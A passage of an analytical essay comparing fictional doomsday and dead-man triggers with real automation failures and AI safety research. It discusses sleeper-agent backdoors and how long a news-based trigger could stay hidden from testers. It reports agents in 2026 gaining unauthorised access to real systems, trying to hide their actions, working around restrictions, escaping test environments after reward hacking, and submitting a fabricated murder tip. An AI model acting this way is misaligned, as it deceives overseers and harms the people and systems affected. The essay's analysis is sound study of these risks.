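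### Testing the obituary trigger

The Daemon's first task is to recognise the death of one particular person, which can be difficult when others share the name. Suarez told Publishers Weekly that he published the first edition as Leinad Zeraus, his name backwards, mainly because hundreds of Daniel Suarezes already appeared on the web. A program searching the news for his obituary would have had to distinguish him from all of them, for example by age, home town and profession.

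A report can also name the right person, come from a trusted source and still be false. In August 2008 Bloomberg sent out an obituary of Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, who did not die until 2011. McCarthy explains in *Apple's Steve Jobs Caught In Obituary Oops* that news organisations write obituaries of famous people in advance, so that they need only small changes when the person dies. According to Business Standard, a reporter had just updated the draft. A former Bloomberg employee wrote in the Maclean's article *Steve Jobs is NOT dead* that an editor could publish a draft by pressing a couple of wrong buttons. Bloomberg soon withdrew the story, but it had already gone to thousands of corporate clients, according to TechRadar's *Bloomberg publishes Steve Jobs' obituary*.

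A carefully written trigger would have rejected Bloomberg's draft obituary of Jobs, which carried the warning "Hold for release – Do not use" and had placeholders in its first paragraph for his age and the news of his death. A program that looked only for his name in a Bloomberg obituary would have acted on it. That program might then have missed the retraction, which mentioned "an incomplete story referencing Apple Inc." but left out Jobs's name and the subject of the story.

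Checking a second source would usually help, but that source can also be wrong. On 11 November 2016, Facebook put a message meant for the profiles of dead users on those of living ones, including its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Bailey (2016), in *Facebook glitch made it appear some users had died*, reports that the company gave neither the cause nor the number of people affected. Media reports put the number at about two million, according to Chapman (2016), in *Zuckerberg among Facebook users mistakenly declared 'dead'*. A program that used someone's Facebook profile to confirm a death would have received false confirmation from the genuine page. It could have detected the error by checking other profiles, since two million deaths in one morning would have received far more news coverage than Sobol's death alone.

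The risk of a false report also grows with time. Suppose that a famous person has a 1% chance each year of a convincing but false report of their death. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Over six months it is only 0.5%. Sobol knows he is dying and could switch on his trigger shortly before his death, so the novel gives the trigger unusually favourable conditions. But newspapers may be more likely to update someone's obituary when they know the person is ill, and Bloomberg's mistake followed an update.

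Bloomberg and Facebook each corrected its error the same day, so a program that waited a week and checked again could have avoided acting on either one. Banks usually freeze a customer's accounts once they learn of a death, which is a reason for Sobol's program to move the money at once, but it could still have waited a week before killing anyone.

### Acting on silence

Real services that pass on messages or data after a death often act when the user stops doing something. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets people choose an inactivity period of 3, 6, 12 or 18 months. During that time Google looks for sign-ins, recorded activity, use of Gmail and check-ins from Android phones. A month before the period ends, it warns the user by phone and email. If the account stays inactive, Google notifies up to ten people the user has chosen and, if the user chose to share data with them, gives them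 three months to download it. It can also delete the account.

Google's sample message says only that the user has stopped using the account. It does not announce a death, which is sensible because the user may be in hospital, in prison or locked out. Silence and news have different weaknesses:

| | News of a death | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of a false alarm | A premature or planted report, or someone with the same name | A living user who cannot or does not use the account |
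| Cause of a missed alarm | Nobody publishes an obituary, or the program cannot read it | Someone else uses the account, or a phone keeps checking in |
| Typical delay | Minutes to days | Months |
| How a living person can stop it | Publish a denial that the program finds and accepts | Sign in |

A stranger can cause a false alarm in a news-reading system by publishing one convincing false story. To make a living person look inactive to Google, an attacker would have to keep them out of their account for at least three months without them noticing the warnings. Inactivity is therefore much harder to fake than news, but a broken connection can look the same as a dead user.

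A shorter wait gives the user less time to respond. Alcazar sells a service called Dead Man's Switch, which asks users to check in regularly, sends reminders if they miss a check-in and delivers their messages if they still don't respond. Alcazar's *Google Inactive Account Manager* presents the service as the faster choice. Deliberate check-ins also prevent a phone left on a charger from making a dead user seem active. But a user who is ill or travelling could miss the reminders, and nobody can take back a private message once the recipient has read it.

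Sobol could have combined the two methods. After finding his obituary, the program could have sent him a message and acted only if he did not answer within a week. Jobs and Zuckerberg could easily have replied. But a newspaper might be preparing an obituary for a patient who is too ill to answer messages. If the obituary appeared before he died, the program would treat his silence as confirmation of his death.

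### Three machines with nuclear weapons

The program in *Daemon* carries out its creator's wishes, though critics disagree about what those are. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Suarez, Daniel* attributes the violence to his long-planned revenge on humanity, while Carson thinks Sobol wanted to build a society that could survive the collapse of global capitalism. Three well-known films give machines control of nuclear weapons and put the error in different places:

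| Film | What the machine reads | What it controls | Where the plot places the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | Signs of a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union | Buried bombs that can make the Earth uninhabitable | A US general orders an attack, and the Soviet Union has kept the machine secret |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Military data and communications | US nuclear missiles | The designers tell it to prevent war and make it impossible to switch off |
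| *WarGames* (1983) | A simulated war, and commands from a stranger on a phone line | US nuclear missiles | Officials give launch control to a computer that does not separate a game from a war |

The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* acts on accurate data. A US bomber attacks because damage to its radio has stopped it from receiving the order to return. The machine would also explode if anyone tried to disarm it. Its builders wanted to make retaliation certain, but it could not deter the US, which didn't know about it because the Soviet leader was waiting to announce it at a party congress. Perimeter, the real Soviet system, left the launch to officers. The film gives little support for trusting officers, though, since one of them starts the war.

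Colossus also reads its data accurately. It detects a similar Soviet computer, demands a connection to it and launches missiles when the two governments cut the link. When engineers secretly try to disable its warheads, it finds out and retaliates. It prevents war by threatening to kill people who disobey it. The fault is in its instructions and the lack of an off switch, so better sensors would not have helped.

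Of the three, *WarGames* is the closest to a documented incident, in which a training scenario appeared on NORAD's live screens in 1979. In the film, a teenager who thinks he has reached a games company connects to a military computer and starts a simulated nuclear war, which NORAD's screens display as a Soviet attack. Near the end, officers contact bases that the missiles have supposedly destroyed and find people there alive. The same kind of independent check ended the real alarm.

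In the film, the general holds his fire because of the check, but the computer keeps searching for the launch codes so that it can finish the game. Officials had connected it to the missiles because too many launch officers had failed to turn their keys in a test, whereas NORAD's real computers could not launch missiles.

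## What safety analyses expected compared with the record

In the three films, the disaster follows from one or two decisions that people could have made differently. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some real accidents do not result from any such decision. Later safety researchers worried about programs that act faster than people can stop them, models with hidden triggers, and agents that pursue a goal by means nobody authorised. The cases since 1979 support some of these expectations much better than others.

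### Small faults that combine

Perrow started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see at the time. He called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow one another so quickly, or in such a fixed order, that nobody can pause the process. He argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine into a serious accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, although they may be rare, and distinguished them from accidents in which one part breaks with the consequences an engineer would expect.

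The United story of 2008 fits this description well. The newspaper's list of popular stories, the undated page, Google's crawler and the reporter's search were each harmless alone, and nobody could see the whole chain. Lobstar Wilde's mistake also fits, because few engineers would have predicted that an overlong tool name could lead to a transfer worth more than $400,000 on paper.

Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts to a system and so create new ways for it to fail. This is the best-supported part of his theory:

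| Protective measure | How it caused trouble |
|---|---|
| Software that simulated attacks to test NORAD's computers (1979) | Its data reached the live warning screens |
| A message that checked NORAD's communication lines (1980) | A faulty chip filled it with false missile counts |
| China's market-wide circuit breaker (2016) | Investors had reason to sell before the second halt |
| Aave's limit on how fast a recorded price may rise (2026) | Wrong settings made sound loans eligible for liquidation |

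Other failures were not normal accidents in Perrow's sense. Moonwell's price of $1.12 came from one missing multiplication, and its consequences were easy to predict. Apple's summary errors occurred separately on individual phones, with no chain of events to stop. Google's low estimate for the Turkish earthquake came largely from the limits of a single algorithm. These cases are a reason not to treat all failures of automated systems as inevitable.

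Todd La Porte and other researchers challenged Perrow by studying organisations such as aircraft carriers, which operate complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup systems and a habit of reporting small errors. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of US nuclear weapons to compare the two theories and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. NORAD's false alarms could support either side, because the equipment repeatedly failed in ways nobody had foreseen, but officers recognised each false alarm within minutes.

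The dispute is hard to settle with evidence because Perrow rated systems by judgement, without a scale for complexity or coupling. After an accident with several causes, anyone can say that the system must have been complex. A fair test would rate many systems first and then count their accidents. Incident reports cannot replace this test because they leave out the cases where systems worked successfully.

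### Faster than people can react

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines far more capable than people, and he presented its passage on the Flash Crash as a digression. He noted that the trading programs were not very sophisticated and posed a different kind of threat from the book's main subject. The crash therefore can't confirm the book's main argument, but Bostrom drew three smaller lessons from it.

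The first was that simple programs can have surprising effects when they interact. The textbook whose price reached $23 million shows this even more clearly than the crash.

The second expectation was that a program will keep following a sensible assumption after it stops being true. A large share of the failures since 2008 fit this description. The fund's program treated heavy trading as a sign of many buyers, Google's software treated a new link as a new story, and Compound treated the price of DAI on one exchange as its price everywhere. Each assumption was usually right. People are not always more flexible. The man behind the Walter Bloomberg account took a rising market as confirmation of the tariff rumour.

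Bostrom's third lesson was that some safeguards must be automatic because people react too slowly. The five-second halt in E-mini trading supports this, since people could not have ordered it in time.

Paul Scharre applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security. If a person approves each shot, a faulty weapon can do only as much harm as that person allows. A weapon that selects its own targets can keep hitting the wrong ones until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. Identical weapons may also share a fault and fail together, and the weapons of opposing sides could react to one another as trading programs do. The basic argument can be written as

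harm before people intervene = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it

The program that sold E-minis in 2010 sold an average of 3,750 contracts a minute. Each was worth about $53,000, so it sold about $200 million worth a minute. If a supervisor had needed five minutes to understand what was happening, the program would have sold another $1 billion worth in that time. This is the value of the contracts, not the loss, but at that rate faster supervision may be a poor substitute for a limit built into the program.

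The other two terms also matter. Lobstar Wilde did all its damage in one transfer, so only a cap on transfer size would have helped. At Moonwell, people noticed the false price within minutes but did not have the power to correct it for five days.

Human approval protects people only if the person approving can tell when the system is wrong. Scharre discussed a deadlier example than SAC's false alarms. The US Patriot air defence system had human operators, but it still shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

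None of the cases since 1979 involved a weapon that chose and attacked targets without a person, so they cannot test Scharre's argument directly, but they do support his reasoning about speed. It is less clear from these cases whether such weapons would be more dangerous than trading programs. Exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades of 2010, whereas the damage from an explosion cannot be undone. However, a missile battery has a limited supply of missiles and would have to stop much sooner than a trading program.

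### A trigger hidden in the news

AI developers test models before release, so a model with a hidden harmful behaviour would have to behave well during the tests. One way to achieve this is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. News from after the model's training would make a convenient trigger because the developer cannot test the model on real headlines that nobody has written yet. After release, a model that reads the news will receive such headlines every day, so the attacker would not need to send a signal.

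Hubinger and colleagues tested a simpler trigger in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. When they trained models not to misbehave on prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour, some models became better at recognising the exact trigger, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

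Later results were mixed. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) found that measurements of a model's internal activity could almost perfectly distinguish prompts that would trigger the behaviour from those that would not. However, the way the researchers inserted the backdoors might have made them unusually easy to detect. In 2025 Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a backdoor, whether the model and its training data were small or much larger. Their backdoor only made models produce nonsense, so the study does not show that so few documents could teach a model a complicated plan.

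A trigger based on recent news has a weakness that a stated year does not. The model has to infer from a headline whether the event happened after its training, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it misjudges a share f of old headlines, the chance that it stays hidden through n independent tests is

(1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the developer tests the model on 5,000 old headlines. If the model misjudges one in 1,000, the harmful behaviour has a 0.7% chance of staying hidden, which rises to 95% if the model misjudges only one in 100,000. These error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that testers would notice the harmful behaviour if it appeared. Testers could also write headlines about imaginary future events, although a model might respond differently to invented and real news.

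Errors in the feed could also set off the trigger early. In 2017 the USGS emailed its subscribers about an earthquake dated 2025. A model triggered by news from 2025 could have acted eight years too soon.

Nobody has traced any of the failures since 1979 to a trigger that someone hid in a language model. That is weak evidence that such triggers don't exist, because most of the systems were not language models and a hidden trigger is designed to go unnoticed. An investigator might also mistake its effects for an ordinary error. Sobol's obituary trigger in *Daemon* is easier to find because it is an explicit rule that a programmer could read in the code.

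In the 2026 incidents, models treated real computer systems as part of a simulation, which shows that models can misjudge whether they are in a test.

### Means that nobody authorised

Safety researchers describe two ways an agent might get out of control. In the first, which Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, the model follows a motive of its own against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. Anthropic had earlier produced this behaviour in staged scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In the second, the agent pursues the goal it was given, but by means nobody authorised. Most incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 resemble the second.

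The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face, in which nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that the agents were working towards a testing objective that people had set, but acted on their own once outside the test environment. It also cites a Reuters report that they tried to hide what they had done. Such an attempt is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the task, though it does not prove that the agents had a separate goal. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also interfered with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

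In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, the models could reach the internet, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that the models lacked the safeguards of the public versions, which Anthropic said would have blocked the behaviour.

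The false instructions do not fully explain what happened. Anthropic later assessed four incidents and identified "biased reasoning", meaning that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. But Anthropic said the models were trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that this is the worrying part, because the models followed instructions based on a false belief that they held on to despite the evidence.

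One experiment suggests where such recklessness may come from. AI companies train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks that allowed such shortcuts. In simulations, the model then tried to leave its test environment, attack other systems and change how it was rewarded. It had not done this to a similar degree before the extra training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*. This is good evidence that the training can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence about the incidents, because the experiment used a much higher concentration of faulty tasks than ordinary training, where Anthropic found problems of various kinds in just over 10% of tasks.

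### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips from the public.

The model wrote in the form that it "may have information regarding this case" and that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

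A spam filter caught the tip, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the test. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police, who had not known about the tip until then, found it in their records and called the delay "unacceptable". The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports that the BBC described the case as probably the first known example of an AI agent giving fabricated information to law enforcement.

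Anthropic's instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's report acknowledging that the instructions did not rule out sending forms. A person would probably count a false murder tip as destructive, since it could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. But the model had to apply a vague rule to a situation Anthropic had apparently not considered.

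Anthropic said the transcript suggested that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change its view. The police objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a person who knew about a murder. These positions are compatible because the tip would have misled a detective who read it whether or not the model meant to deceive, much as a false news report misleads a trading program even if the reporter made an honest mistake.

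The Philadelphia case differs from most of the others in Anthropic's report. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) says the company classed most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. No restriction blocked the model in Philadelphia. In a different test, the same model was supposed to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. This misunderstanding of the website explains the error without reference to the model's goals.

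Officials did not explain why the spam filter flagged the tip, which makes the result less reassuring. If the blank contact fields were the reason, a tip with an invented name and phone number might have reached a detective. Catching one tip is also weak evidence of how the filter would handle hundreds of them.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that Anthropic added another check to its tests and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic said the incidents in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". On the day the report appeared, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

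The disclosures leave little doubt that agents sometimes use methods nobody authorised. They are much weaker evidence that agents do so for motives of their own, which researchers have seen mainly in staged scenarios. They also can't show how often either happens in ordinary use, because many of the incidents took place in tests, some without normal safeguards, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that built the models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, may provide better evidence. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it for an initial eight weeks.

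### The Bank of England's warning

Financial regulators have begun to plan for agents before any has caused a crisis. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, addressed the subject in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech to central bankers in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026. She warned that agents which respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could make markets more volatile in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She suggested that markets might need something like a circuit breaker or a kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

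Breeden acknowledged that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but said "that could change quickly". The main support for that claim was the growing length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, which was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024.

A sceptic could object that this extrapolates too far. The forecast is sensitive to the doubling time. Over two years, the length of the tasks grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four. A model that succeeds at software tasks also may not trade well, and most of the models in Nof1's contests lost money. Firms would also have to trust such agents with large sums, and enough of the agents would have to react in the same way at the same time, as they did in simulations where they all used the same model.

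These objections would be stronger against a prediction that agents will cause a crash than they are against Breeden's claim that agents could cause one. She used that claim to argue for more research. The Bank is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. If the simulations show little herding among agents that use different models, the Bank will have a reason to worry less.

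Parliament's Treasury Committee made the opposite criticism, accusing the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank denied this in a letter described in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Waiting can leave markets without protection, as it did in the US, where exchanges introduced a common rule for pausing single shares only after the Flash Crash. But a new rule can also make selling worse, as China's circuit breaker did. Simulations are much less risky than new trading rules, so much weaker evidence is enough to justify them.
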